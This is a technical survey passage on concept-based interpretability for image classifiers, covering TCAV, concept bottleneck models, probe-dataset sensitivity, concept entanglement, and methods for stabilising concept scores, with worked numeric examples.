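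Yuksekgonul and colleagues also tested a hybrid that adds a second prediction made directly from the activation. Higher is better for every measure they report.

| Dataset | Measure | Original | Post-hoc bottleneck | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 (everyday objects) | Accuracy | 0.888 | 0.777 | 0.871 |
| CIFAR100 (finer classes) | Accuracy | 0.701 | 0.520 | 0.680 |
| COCO-Stuff (objects in scenes) | Mean average precision | 0.770 | 0.741 | 0.768 |
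| CUB (birds) | Accuracy | 0.612 | 0.588 | 0.610 |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | Area under ROC curve | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
| ISIC (skin lesions) | Area under ROC curve | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |

The paper describes the bottleneck's performance as comparable to the original model's on every dataset except CIFAR100. This seems generous, since the bottleneck loses 11 points on CIFAR10 and more than 8 on ISIC.

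The hybrid recovers most of the lost performance, but its concept weights explain only part of the output. If the concepts contribute 2 to a zebra logit of 6 and the direct prediction contributes 4, the explanation covers a third of the logit. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that the direct prediction mostly corrected mistakes, though they accept that it may dominate when the concepts are insufficient. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) also says that this kind of direct connection preserves performance but makes the model less faithful to the bottleneck.

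Post-hoc bottlenecks only partly work on a model as it stands. They keep the frozen layers but replace the classifier, which changes some predictions. On CIFAR100, accuracy fell from 70% to 52%, so the two models must disagree on at least 18% of the photographs. If the owner keeps using the original model and uses the bottleneck only to explain it, the bottleneck is a surrogate, and the owner needs to measure how closely it matches the original.

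Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, also remove the need for concept labels. They ask the language model GPT-3 to list features of each class, which serve as the concepts. They then use CLIP, a model trained on images and text, to score how well each training image matches each concept. Finally, they fit a linear map from the frozen network's activations to those scores, drop the concepts whose scores the map reproduces poorly, and train a sparse classifier on the rest.

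On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, accuracy fell from 76.1% to 72.0%. Sparsity alone may account for nearly half of this drop, since a standard network with a similarly sparse final layer reached 74.4%. On four other datasets, accuracy fell by between 2.4 and 5.0 points. Training took at most 20 hours on a single graphics processor.

Label-free methods depend on an image-text model that represents the subject's concepts reliably. Yuksekgonul and colleagues warn that CLIP is less reliable for specialised concepts such as the blue-whitish veil, a sign of melanoma. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) adapts the approach to chest X-rays by using a version of CLIP trained on medical images. This option is available only in fields where such a specialised model exists.

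Good accuracy is no evidence that the concept scores mean what their names suggest. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* that bottlenecks built from random directions can reach competitive accuracy. For example, in the two-number layer, we could pick two arbitrary directions, (1, 1) and (1, −1), and name them "striped" and "hooves". An activation of (5, 4) would then score 9 and 1. Half the sum of the scores is 5 and half their difference is 4, so the classifier can recover the original activation and predict as well as before. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues prove that this recovery is possible whenever the activations lie in a flat subspace with no more dimensions than there are random directions.

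Even carefully chosen concepts can be scored inaccurately for two reasons, according to the same paper. The concept photographs may look different from the task photographs, or the image-text model may make systematic errors, such as always detecting "sky" and "clouds" together. An evaluator can check for the first problem by training a simple classifier to tell the two sets of photographs apart. The more easily the classifier separates them, the larger the expected error in the concept scores.

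### Explaining the model or replacing it

Kim and colleagues argued from the cost of replacing a working model, but that argument is now weaker. For everyday photographs, a label-free bottleneck now takes less than a day of computing and needs no concept labels. The remaining drawbacks are the loss of a few points of accuracy and the work of testing and approving a new model. Specialised fields without a suitable image-text model still need concept labels.

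There are also reasons other than cost to explain the existing model. Rudin describes a medical network that had picked up on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which indicated the type of machine and not the patient's condition. A hospital that wants to know whether its own network did this last year has to examine that network, because a replacement would explain only its own predictions. Rudin accepts that even an explanation added afterwards would have exposed the problem. Crabbé and van der Schaar add that a bottleneck requires the developer to choose the concepts before training. When nobody knows which concepts matter for a task, it makes more sense to train first and investigate later.

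Rudin wants interpretable models used from the start for high-stakes decisions, such as bail and medical treatment, and denies that they must be less accurate. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but a model with three rules based on age, sex and past offences predicted arrests about equally well on data from one Florida county. This is strong evidence for records with meaningful columns, where Rudin makes the claim most firmly. For images, the bottleneck results are mixed, with no loss of accuracy on knee X-rays but some on birds and ImageNet.

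She also argues that an explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because a perfectly faithful one would make the original model unnecessary. That holds for explanations meant to reproduce the model's output. A TCAV score measures only the share of inputs with positive sensitivity, and that measurement can be exact. But a judge or doctor usually needs to know why the model reached a particular decision, which a TCAV score can't show.

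Rudin's preference for interpretable models is harder to apply to concept bottlenecks than to the three-rule model. The three-rule model uses recorded facts such as a person's age, whereas a bottleneck uses concepts such as "bone spur" that a network estimates from pixels. The layers that produce these estimates are as opaque as they would be without the bottleneck, and leakage can make even the readable part of the model misleading.

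Rudin suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. Her weaker proposal would require organisations to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. The weaker proposal suits image networks better, because it would let buyers and regulators decide whether to accept a difference such as 19.9% of birds misidentified instead of 17.5%. It would need a test for leakage, since a developer can otherwise make a bottleneck as accurate as a black box by letting it behave like one.

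## Can it test concepts the model was never trained to label?

TCAV users define a concept by choosing pictures that show it, so the concept need not appear among the network's training labels. A concept bottleneck model, by contrast, has a fixed list of concepts. With TCAV, a hospital could sort its X-rays by scanner and test whether a network responds to scanner type, even if the training labels didn't include it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, cite a hip-fracture network that relied on scanner type.

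Testing a concept the model was never trained to label has two requirements. The concept must be visible in the kind of input the network accepts, so you can test an image network only for concepts that can be pictured. The examples must also have little in common besides the concept, which is much harder to arrange.

### Gender, race and texture in two image classifiers

Kim and colleagues tested colours, textures, objects, genders and races on GoogleNet and Inception V3, two widely used classifiers of everyday photographs. None of these concepts was a class label in either network. The example pictures came from an image search engine and from collections that other researchers had labelled.

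Some results matched common sense, such as the importance of "red" for fire engines and "Siberian husky" for dogsleds. Others pointed to bias. "Female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and one race to "ping-pong ball". Earlier researchers had noticed the link between race and ping-pong balls by looking at pictures, and TCAV quantified it. The effect of race grew stronger towards the final layer, whereas "striped" already influenced the zebra class in earlier layers.

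For "dumbbell", 30 pictures per concept from a search engine were enough to show that "arms" mattered more than the other concepts tested. An older experiment that used a different method makes this result more convincing. Researchers generated a picture to activate a neuron for dumbbells, and the picture showed a dumbbell with an arm holding it.

Kim and colleagues offer no such second source of evidence for the apron result. The score is also relative, so it shows only that "female" stood out from the other concepts in the comparison. Photographs of women may differ from other photographs in clothing and setting as well as gender. An evaluator should treat the score as tentative and check it, for example by comparing how often the network recognises aprons on men and on women.

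Kim and colleagues also describe a quick way to check what a CAV represents. They take pictures that were not used to fit the CAV and sort them by the cosine similarity between their activations and the CAV. When they sorted striped pictures by a "CEO" vector, the top three were pinstripes, perhaps because CEOs wear pinstriped suits and ties. When they sorted neckties by a "model women" vector, the top three all showed women wearing ties. A user who expected the "CEO" vector to represent seniority would learn that it partly represents clothing.

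### Where the doctor disagreed

Kim and colleagues then applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, from photographs of the retina. The network assigns a level from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most advanced stage). Doctors assign the same grades by looking for signs such as microaneurysms or scars from laser treatment, and the study used these signs as its concepts.

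At level 4, the signs that doctors associate with that level had high scores and an irrelevant sign had a low one. At level 1, aneurysms that the paper calls HMA had a relatively high score, although they are more common at level 2 and doctors treat them as evidence of a higher level. The network also often graded level 1 patients as level 2. The doctor Kim and colleagues consulted said she would like to tell the model to give HMA less importance at level 1.

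The case shows how an expert can use her own vocabulary to question a network, but it explains the grading errors less well. A high score for HMA at level 1 means moving an activation towards HMA raises the level 1 logit, which by itself would make the network more likely to choose level 1. To explain the errors, HMA would have to raise the level 2 logit more, and the level 1 score doesn't measure that. TCAV also gave the doctor no way to make the correction she wanted.

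### The same concept from two collections of pictures

Two people who test the same concept will usually collect different pictures. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) studied how much this matters by explaining the same network twice with each of several methods. The network sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The first explanation used ADE20k, a set of 19,733 pictures with labelled objects and parts, and the second used Pascal, a similar set of 10,103.

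One method was a simple surrogate that predicts the network's output from the concept labels. The concepts with the largest weights often changed completely.

| Scene | Main concepts with ADE20k | Main concepts with Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | Grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | Plaything, road |
| Corn field | Field, plant, sky, streetlight | Tyre, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Bedroom | Bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | Bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |

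Another method, NetDissect, names the concept that each neuron responds to. It gave 60 of 123 neurons very different names when it used the ADE20k dataset than when it used Pascal. For example, it labeled one neuron a pool table detector using ADE20k and a horse detector using Pascal.

For TCAV, Ramaswamy and colleagues computed two CAVs for each of 32 concepts, one from ADE20k and one from Pascal. The two vectors for a concept had an average cosine similarity of less than 0.09, or an angle of about 85 degrees. The most similar pair, for "ceiling", had a similarity of 0.27. Yet the vectors detected their concepts well. Their average AUC, the probability of ranking a random picture with the concept above a random picture without it, was 92% on ADE20k and 88% on Pascal.

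For the five zebras from earlier, the CAV (0.8, 0.6) gave a score of 0.8. Suppose a second collection of striped photographs gives the CAV (−0.6, 0.8), at a right angle to the first. The sensitivities become −0.20, −0.20, 0.62, −2.00 and −0.10, and the score falls to 0.2. Two users, each with one of the collections, would reach opposite conclusions about whether stripes count for or against "zebra".

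Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the vectors but not the TCAV scores, so they didn't show how often a conclusion reverses. Some of the difference may also be ordinary instability, since the SVM vectors in the FastCAV experiments varied a good deal when only the random pictures changed. Their average similarity of 0.40 was still far above 0.09, although the two experiments used different networks and classifiers.

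The likely cause is that the datasets show the same things differently. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal pictures but only 0.5% of ADE20k pictures. According to the supplement to *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Pascal bedrooms tend to show a person or animal asleep on a bed, while ADE20k bedrooms show the whole room.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data, and their supplement includes a test for this resemblance. The evaluator records the network's predictions on the probe pictures, then resets the final layer and retrains it to reproduce those predictions. The retrained layer matched 63.7% of the original predictions on Pascal and 75.7% on ADE20k. For a different model, tested on bird photographs that resembled its training data, the figure was 89.3%.

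The supplement calls these figures strict upper bounds on how much of the model an explanation from that probe dataset can cover. That seems too strong, because the original final layer would reproduce every prediction. The shortfall therefore reflects what the retrained layer could learn from the available pictures, and ADE20k's advantage may come partly from having nearly twice as many pictures. The test is still useful as a warning when the match is poor.

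This advice makes customization less convenient. Thirty pictures from a search engine are easy to get, but they may look nothing like the X-rays or security footage a network was built for. A user who must use such pictures should collect a second set from another source and report both scores.

### Concepts that are harder to recognise than the class

Explaining "bathroom" by "toilet" suggests that the network first recognises the toilet and then infers the bathroom. Ramaswamy and colleagues doubted this and measured how well a classifier can learn each concept and each class. They used average precision, which is high when the pictures a classifier ranks first contain the concept, and normalised it so that rare and common concepts are comparable.

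The median for the concepts in Broden, a large collection that includes ADE20k and Pascal, was 7.6%, compared with 37.5% for the scenes. For bird attributes it was 2.3%, compared with 65.9% for the species. IBD, a method that splits a prediction into contributions from concepts, was also used to explain ten scenes. Every scene had at least one concept among its top five that was harder to learn than the scene. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, but its five concepts ranged from 39.9% for "toilet" down to 9.6% for "screen door".

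They conclude that an explanation can be correct only if its concepts are easier to learn than the class. A network that cannot recognise a screen door is unlikely to find bathrooms by looking for one. But a network can combine several unreliable clues into a reliable answer. If it judges each of five signs of a bathroom correctly 70% of the time, with independent errors, and goes with the majority, it will be right about 84% of the time. The class is then easier to recognise than any of the signs, even though the network uses nothing else.

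The comparison also favours the classes because their figures come from networks trained to recognise them, while the concept figures come from linear classifiers added to a network trained for something else. Koh and colleagues showed with their bird bottlenecks how much better a network recognises concepts when it is trained on them.

Ramaswamy and colleagues advise using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class. Given the objections above, it may be better to treat a harder concept as a warning sign than to exclude it automatically. An evaluator can compare the concept classifier's performance on held-out images with the network's performance on the class, and ask for further evidence when a concept that the network barely recognises receives a high importance score.

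### Red triangles

A vector can also represent more than its name suggests. Nicolson and colleagues call two concepts entangled when the vector for one also separates examples of the other. They trained three networks on synthetic pictures of coloured, textured shapes, changing only the relation between "red" and "triangle":

- In the first dataset, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely.
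- In the second, triangles were the only red shapes, though triangles could have other colours.
- In the third, red and triangles always occurred together.

The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" had no positive similarity in the first network and slight positive similarity in the second. In the third, they were almost as similar to each other as repeated CAVs for a single concept.

Even the small similarity affected the TCAV scores. Nicolson and colleagues tested the class "striped triangles", which by definition has nothing to do with colour. In the first network, only "stripes" and "triangle" had high scores across several layers, but in the second, "red" did too. Yet the second network correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures containing a striped triangle, so the researchers think it unlikely that this network used red at all.

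Perfect accuracy shows that the network didn't need red, but the network could still have used it. Red guarantees a triangle in the second dataset, so detecting red might raise the logit a little without ever changing the network's answer. TCAV would count such a weak effect as much as a strong one. In either case, a reader who took the high score to mean that the network depends on red would be wrong.

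Entanglement can also be negative. Each object in these pictures has only one colour, and the vectors for different colours often pointed partly away from each other, so the "red" vector also meant "not blue" and "not green".

Nicolson and colleagues recommend detecting entanglement by computing the cosine similarity between every pair of CAVs and checking whether the related concepts are the ones the user expected. For the apron result, this would mean comparing the CAV for "female" with the CAVs for concepts such as "kitchen" and "long hair".

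Choosing different comparison pictures can sometimes remove the problem. Suppose a layer's first number measures red and its second measures triangles. If the "red" examples are all red triangles at (1, 1) and the comparison pictures contain neither concept and lie at (0, 0), the CAV is (0.71, 0.71). A class that depends only on triangles, with a gradient of (0, 1), then has a sensitivity to "red" of 0.71. If the user instead compares red triangles with triangles of other colours at (0, 1), the CAV is (1, 0) and the sensitivity is 0, the correct value. This works for the second dataset but not for the third, which has no triangles of other colours.

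### Stripes on the left

A CAV can encode position in the same way. If most of the striped objects in the probe dataset are on the left of the image, the CAV may represent "striped, on the left". In a convolutional network, the usual type for images in these experiments, an activation is a grid with several numbers at each position. Nicolson and colleagues arrange the CAV's entries in the same grid and compute the length of the vector at each position, which they call its spatial norm.

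In a layer with two positions, left and right, and two numbers at each, a CAV of (0.8, 0.6) on the left and (0, 0) on the right has spatial norms of 1 and 0. If a zebra stands on the right and the gradient is (0, 0) on the left and (1, 0.5) on the right, the sensitivity to this CAV is 0. If the zebra stood on the left and the two gradient values were swapped, the sensitivity would be 1.10.

Nicolson and colleagues confirmed the effect by placing the concepts on one side of their synthetic pictures and by greying out parts of real ones. The spatial norms followed the concept's position. They also trained a network to recognise "striped triangles on the left". Vectors for stripes and triangles on the left had high scores, but vectors for the same concepts on the right often did not differ significantly from random vectors. A user who suspects that a network treats a concept differently depending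 on its position can test it in this way.

A user who wants a CAV to detect a concept regardless of position should plot its spatial norms and look for blank areas. In a network that predicts whether a skin lesion is melanoma, the CAV for "dark borders" had high norms mainly along the top edge. Nicolson and colleagues retrained the CAV after randomly flipping the example pictures horizontally and vertically. The norms became only slightly more even, but the classifier's accuracy improved. Spatial norms can't reveal dependence on position in transformers, although preliminary evidence suggests that CAVs can depend on position there too.

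### What the concept is compared with

The melanoma study also shows that the vector's meaning depends partly on the pictures chosen as examples without the concept. Nicolson and colleagues used dermatologists' labels for 12 medical concepts, some in opposed pairs, such as regular and irregular vascular structures. The classifiers were little better than guessing when the negative set consisted of random pictures, but accuracy rose to between 60% and 75% when it consisted of pictures that lacked the structure altogether.

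A more serious problem was that, for the better classifiers, the vectors for opposite concepts were often the most similar. "Regular vascular structures" had a similarity of 0.11 with "irregular vascular structures" and zero or less with every other concept. Nicolson and colleagues suspect this happened because the two concepts shared a negative set. The pattern disappeared when they used random negatives.

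This can happen in a hypothetical layer that outputs two numbers for each lesion. The first measures how much vascular structure the lesion has, and the second measures how regular that structure is. Lesions with regular vascular structure lie at (3, 1), those with irregular structure at (3, −1), those with none at (0, 0), and random lesions at (2, 0) on average. The vectors below are differences between group means.

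| Negative set | Vector for "regular" | Vector for "irregular" | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure absent | (3, 1) | (3, −1) | 0.8 |
| Random lesions | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 0 |
| The opposite concept | (0, 2) | (0, −2) | −1 |

With the first negative set, both vectors mostly represent the presence of vascular structures. Only the third set gives vectors that represent regularity alone. These are relative CAVs, which suit a user who wants to know whether irregularity matters when vascular structures are present. The negative set should therefore differ from the examples only in the property being tested, and users should report which negatives they chose along with the score.

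The TCAV scores in this study didn't show that anything was wrong. With both negative sets, irregular and atypical signs scored high for malignant lesions, as a dermatologist would expect. Nicolson and colleagues still concluded that neither set could produce meaningful scores, because one led to inaccurate classifiers and the other led to vectors that didn't match their names.

### Present in the activations but unused

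Even a perfect set of examples doesn't establish whether the network uses the concept. A layer passes on information that later layers may need for any of the classes, and much of it is irrelevant to a given class. For example, a network might use grass to recognise golf courses but not zebras.

Suppose the second number in a layer measures grass and the zebra logit depends only on the first. Photographs with grass centre on (1, 5) and photographs without grass centre on (1, 1). A linear classifier can separate them almost perfectly, and its CAV is (0, 1). The gradient of the zebra logit is (1, 0), so the sensitivity is 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0 for every zebra. The layer represents grass clearly, but the network doesn't use that information to compute the zebra logit.

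Classifier accuracy can't show whether a concept affects the zebra logit, because the calculation stops at the chosen layer. Kim and colleagues instead used accuracy to find where in a network a concept can be read from the activations. Colours were easy to read in every layer, while accuracy for objects and other complex concepts rose in the higher layers.

Conceptual sensitivity does account for the logit, but it gives the right answer only if the vector represents the right concept, as in the red triangle example. An evaluator needs high accuracy before relying on a TCAV score, but should not accept accuracy as a substitute for it.

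### Concepts that nobody thought to test

All of these remedies assume that the user has a concept in mind. Adebayo and colleagues, including TCAV's first author, Been Kim, asked what happens when the user doesn't. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays after adding a meaningless signal (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to every picture in one age group. They counted a network as flawed if it assigned more than 85% of other pictures to that age group once the signal was added.

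TCAV exposed the reliance on the tag and the stripes when these were among the concepts tested, but it struggled with the blur even when blur was included. When Adebayo and colleagues tested only the ordinary medical concepts, a statistical test could not distinguish the scores of a flawed network from those of a sound one. TCAV was less prone to false alarms than saliency maps, which often highlighted the signal in networks that ignored it.

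They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate dog-breed classifiers from 1 (definitely would not recommend) to 5 (definitely would). They told some participants that the network might rely on a spurious signal. The table gives the median ratings.

| What participants saw | Sound network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Flawed network, no warning | Flawed network, warning |
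|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Saliency maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only participants who had both TCAV and a warning rejected the flawed network. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that TCAV helps when people know what to look for. However, TCAV users' median rating for the flawed network was one point below their median for the sound one, with or without the warning. The warning may have made them more suspicious of both networks without helping them tell the two apart.

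Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations can contain evidence of an unknown flaw that people fail to see. For each of three artificial signals, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the two groups, using explanations of 70 networks from each, and tested it on the remaining 30. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The classifier was right 72–100% of the time with saliency maps, but only 57–74% with a concept method called CME. On pictures that did not contain the signal, its accuracy with CME was 53–65%.

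The reply is weak support for customization. Cardozo and colleagues didn't test TCAV, and the concept method they did test was the weakest of the three methods overall. They also trained their classifier on 140 networks whose flaws were already known, whereas an auditor usually has one network and no such examples.

The auditor needs good guesses about which concepts to test, and the best source is how the data was collected, including the hospitals, scanners, tags, rulers and picture borders involved. Adebayo and colleagues add that the user must test each concept against the class it accompanies, so a tag that appears only on X-rays of young children may not show up in the scores for adults. Testing 20 suspected concepts against five age groups takes 100 tests for a single layer. Unsupervised concept methods can turn up candidates that nobody listed, but only if a person can recognise them.

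## Does one number fairly summarise a whole class?

Testing 20 concepts against five age groups of 1,000 X-rays each produces 100,000 conceptual sensitivities. TCAV reduces them to 100 scores, which an auditor can rank and compare. Saliency maps can't be condensed like this. Schrouff, Baur and colleagues point out in *Best of both worlds* (2021) that a pixel's importance applies to one image, so averaging it over many images doesn't show which pixels matter in general. The central pixel may show a zebra's flank in one photograph and grass in the next. A CAV is the same direction for every input, so a user can combine the results across images.

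### What the score leaves out

The five zebra photographs had sensitivities of 1.10, 0.10, −0.16, 1.00 and 0.30, which gave a TCAV score of 0.8. Dividing each sensitivity by 100 would leave the score at 0.8, because four of the five would still be positive.

The two sets of sensitivities describe very different networks. Suppose the first photograph has a zebra logit of 6 and a horse logit of 4 in both networks, and we move its activation two units away from "striped". If the sensitivity stays constant and the horse logit doesn't change, the zebra logit falls to 3.8 in the first network, and the prediction changes to "horse". In the second network it falls only to 5.978, so the prediction is still "zebra".

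Kim and colleagues say that a metric could also be based on the size of the sensitivities. Schrouff and colleagues explain that signs are used because sensitivities have no known scale. A value of 0.3 may be large in one layer and small in another.

A score of 0.5 is especially hard to interpret. If half the cats in a class are tabbies and half have plain coats, a network that ignores stripes could score 0.5, but so could one that treats stripes as evidence for "cat" in tabbies and against it in plain cats.

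| Photograph | Sensitivity, stripes ignored | Sensitivity, opposite effects |
|---|---|---|
| Tabby 1 | 0.01 | 2 |
| Tabby 2 | −0.01 | 2 |
| Plain cat 1 | 0.01 | −2 |
| Plain cat 2 | −0.01 | −2 |
| TCAV score | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mean sensitivity | 0 | 0 |
| Mean size, ignoring the sign | 0.01 | 2 |

Taking the mean instead of counting signs doesn't help, because the positive and negative effects cancel. The significance test makes the problem worse, because scores around 0.5 fail it and a user would discard "striped" for both networks.

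A score of 0 is ambiguous too, because TCAV counts a sensitivity of exactly zero as not positive. In the earlier example of a network that uses grass to recognise golf courses but not zebras, the zebra logit has a sensitivity of 0 to "grass" in every zebra photograph. The TCAV score is therefore 0, the same as it would be if grass strongly lowered the zebra logit in every photograph.

### Explaining one input and the class together

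Schrouff and colleagues showed the problem with ignoring the size of sensitivities by training a small network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. The bars were red or green, independently of their orientation, and the network classified every test picture correctly. Its activations still encoded colour, and TCAV found colour significant in two of the three layers. The sensitivities to colour were smaller than those to orientation, but the TCAV score doesn't reflect this difference.

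Reporting the raw sensitivities would only partly solve the problem. A sensitivity is the slope at one point, and Schrouff and colleagues note that a high value doesn't measure how much the concept contributed to the prediction. Moving towards the concept might raise a probability from 0.90 to 0.92, or from 0.10 to 0.90.

Their alternative, Integrated Conceptual Sensitivity (ICS), compares the input with a baseline, a reference point that stands for the absence of information. It adds up the slopes along the straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies by the distance covered in the CAV's direction. With a for the input's activation, a′ for the baseline's and v for a CAV of length 1,

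ICS = [(a − a′) · v] × [average sensitivity between a′ and a]

The baseline can be a black image, or the input's own activation with some of the concept removed, a′ = a − λv. In the second case, the formula reduces to the output at a minus the output at a′. For example, if a zebra image has activation (5, 4), the striped CAV is (0.8, 0.6) and λ is 2, the baseline is (3.4, 2.8). If the probability of "zebra" is 0.84 at the original activation and 0.54 at the baseline, the ICS is 0.30.

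The class score is the average of these values. If the five zebras have ICS values of 0.30, 0.02, −0.05, 0.25 and 0.08, the class score is 0.12, and the user can see which photographs account for it. If the network ignores a concept, the values are near zero, and so is their average. In the bars experiment, ICS did not give the irrelevant concept a significant score.

ICS depends on the choice of baseline, and Schrouff and colleagues found that the best baseline varied between datasets. The average ICS would also still be near zero for the cats with opposite effects, although their individual values would show the two groups.

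Wenkmann and Garreau name two other ways to get local explanations from TCAV. CAVLI combines it with LIME, which explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input. Visual-TCAV adds saliency maps that show where the concept appears in the picture.

### More examples do not always steady the score

The sign of a sensitivity is also unstable when the sensitivity is close to zero. Using ten times as many random examples cuts the variance of a CAV to a tenth, and Wenkmann and Garreau proved that the variance of each input's sensitivity falls at the same rate. They expected the variance of the TCAV score to fall at that rate too, but in most of their experiments it levelled off.

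They attribute this to borderline inputs, whose true sensitivity is at or near zero. Suppose an input's true sensitivity is exactly 0, and the measured value varies around it with a standard deviation of 0.1. The measured value is then positive half the time. With 100 times as many examples, the standard deviation drops to 0.01, but the value is still positive half the time. For an input with a true sensitivity of 0.05, the same increase in examples raises the chance of a positive value from 69% to almost 100%.

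The signs of borderline inputs can also change together, because they all depend on the same CAV. Suppose 10 of a class's 100 photographs are borderline. If their signs changed independently, the changes would largely cancel and the class score would have a standard deviation of about 0.016. If all 10 changed together, the score would shift by 0.10 and have a standard deviation of 0.05.

Wenkmann and Garreau varied the number of random examples from 10 to 300 and fitted curves to the variance of the score. In the fitted curves, the variance levels off at about 0.001 for a ResNet-50 layer (a standard deviation of 0.04) and at 0.023 for one layer of a network that classifies film reviews (a standard deviation of 0.15). With a standard deviation of 0.15, a true average of 0.6 could easily appear as 0.45 or 0.75.

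Those CAVs came from logistic regression. On the same film-review layer, the curve for difference-of-means CAVs falls almost to zero, so the choice of CAV method can matter as much as the number of examples. The classifier's random starting point had little effect.

Wenkmann and Garreau recommend dividing the random examples among several CAVs and averaging their TCAV scores to get a stable score. Averaging s independent scores divides the variance by s. Users who want to steer a network's behaviour need a stable CAV, and for this Wenkmann and Garreau recommend computing a single CAV by difference of means, with as many examples as possible.

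### How noisy is a single vote?

Schnoor and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about scores. They recommend using all the examples for one CAV and changing how TCAV counts the signs. Their argument starts from a model of one fixed input, with μ for its true sensitivity. A CAV trained on N examples gives a measured sensitivity S, which follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ²/N. The constant σ describes how much the examples vary. The signal-to-noise ratio is

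r = μ / (σ / √N) = √N × μ / σ

Plain TCAV gives the input a vote of 1 if S is positive and 0 otherwise. The vote is 1 with probability Φ(r), the share of a standard bell curve below r. A vote that equals 1 with probability p has variance p(1 − p). For a neutral concept, μ and r are both 0, so p is 1/2 and the variance is 1/4. This is the largest possible variance for any score between 0 and 1, and it doesn't depend on N.

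Averaging the votes of five CAVs cuts the variance to 1/20. However, each CAV has only a fifth of the examples, so the ratio falls from r to r/√5. With r = 0.4, the average vote moves closer to 0.5, from Φ(0.4) = 0.655 to Φ(0.179) = 0.571.

α-TCAV replaces the hard vote with a smooth one, Φ(αS). A measured sensitivity of 0 gets a vote of 0.5, and the vote approaches 0 or 1 as the sensitivity moves away from zero. The number α sets the sharpness. A very small α makes every vote close to 0.5, and a very large one gives the hard vote again. Schnoor and colleagues derive two settings:

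- The calibrated setting is α = √N / σ. The vote is then the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, given the measured one, if all true values were equally likely beforehand.
- The matched setting is the calibrated one divided by √(s − 1). It gives the same mean vote as an average over s CAVs. For five CAVs, it is half as sharp as the calibrated setting.

If κ is the sharpness relative to the calibrated setting (1 for calibrated, 0.5 for matched to five CAVs), the mean vote is Φ(κr / √(1 + κ²)). For a neutral concept, the variance is arcsin(κ² / (1 + κ²)) / (2π), which is 1/12 when κ is 1 and about 0.032 when κ is 0.5.

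| Vote for one input | Variance, neutral concept | Mean, r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain TCAV | 1/4 = 0.250 | 0.655 |
| Average over five CAVs | 1/20 = 0.050 | 0.571 |
| α-TCAV, matched | 0.032 | 0.571 |
| α-TCAV, calibrated | 1/12 = 0.083 | 0.611 |

The matched vote requires only one CAV, and it has the same mean as the average over five CAVs with about a third less variance. Low variance alone is no reason to prefer it, since a program that always returned 0.5 would have no variance. The calibrated vote varies more but has a clearer meaning.

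Wenkmann and Garreau's advice still makes sense for anyone who keeps the hard vote, since averaging reduces its variance from 1/4 to 1/20. But the average depends on how the user divides the examples. If an input has a ratio of 2 when one CAV uses all the examples, its expected vote is 0.98 with that CAV, 0.81 when the examples are split among five CAVs and 0.67 when they are split among 20. Two users with the same network and photographs could report quite different scores, so users should state how many examples went into each CAV.

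### Correcting for noise in each photograph

The model describes one input, but a class contains many, and the noise differs between them. Schnoor and colleagues therefore divide each measured sensitivity, S, by its own standard deviation, τ, before taking the smooth vote. The class score is the average of Φ(κS/τ) over the inputs in the class.

For the five zebras, suppose each number in the striped CAV varies independently between sets of examples with a standard deviation of 0.5. The noise for each photograph is then 0.5 times the length of its gradient. The first gradient, (1, 0.5), has length 1.12, so τ is 0.56.

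| Zebra photograph | S | τ | S / τ | Plain vote | Calibrated vote | Matched vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 0.56 | 1.97 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| 3 | −0.16 | 0.32 | −0.50 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 0.89 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 1.90 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| Class score | | | | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.68 |

Photographs 2 and 4 get the same vote because, although one sensitivity is ten times the other, its noise is also ten times as large. Dividing all the gradients by 100 would also divide every τ by 100 and leave the votes unchanged. The corrected score therefore measures confidence in the sign. Like plain TCAV, it does not show how large the sensitivities are, so users who want to know how strongly a concept affects the output still need another measure.

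The noise is fairly easy to estimate for a difference of means. The user takes the dot product of each example's activation with the photograph's gradient, which gives one number per example. The noise variance, τ², is the variance of these numbers among the concept examples divided by the number of concept examples, plus the same quantity for the random examples. If the variances are 9 and 6 and there are 60 examples of each kind, τ² is 9/60 + 6/60 = 0.25.

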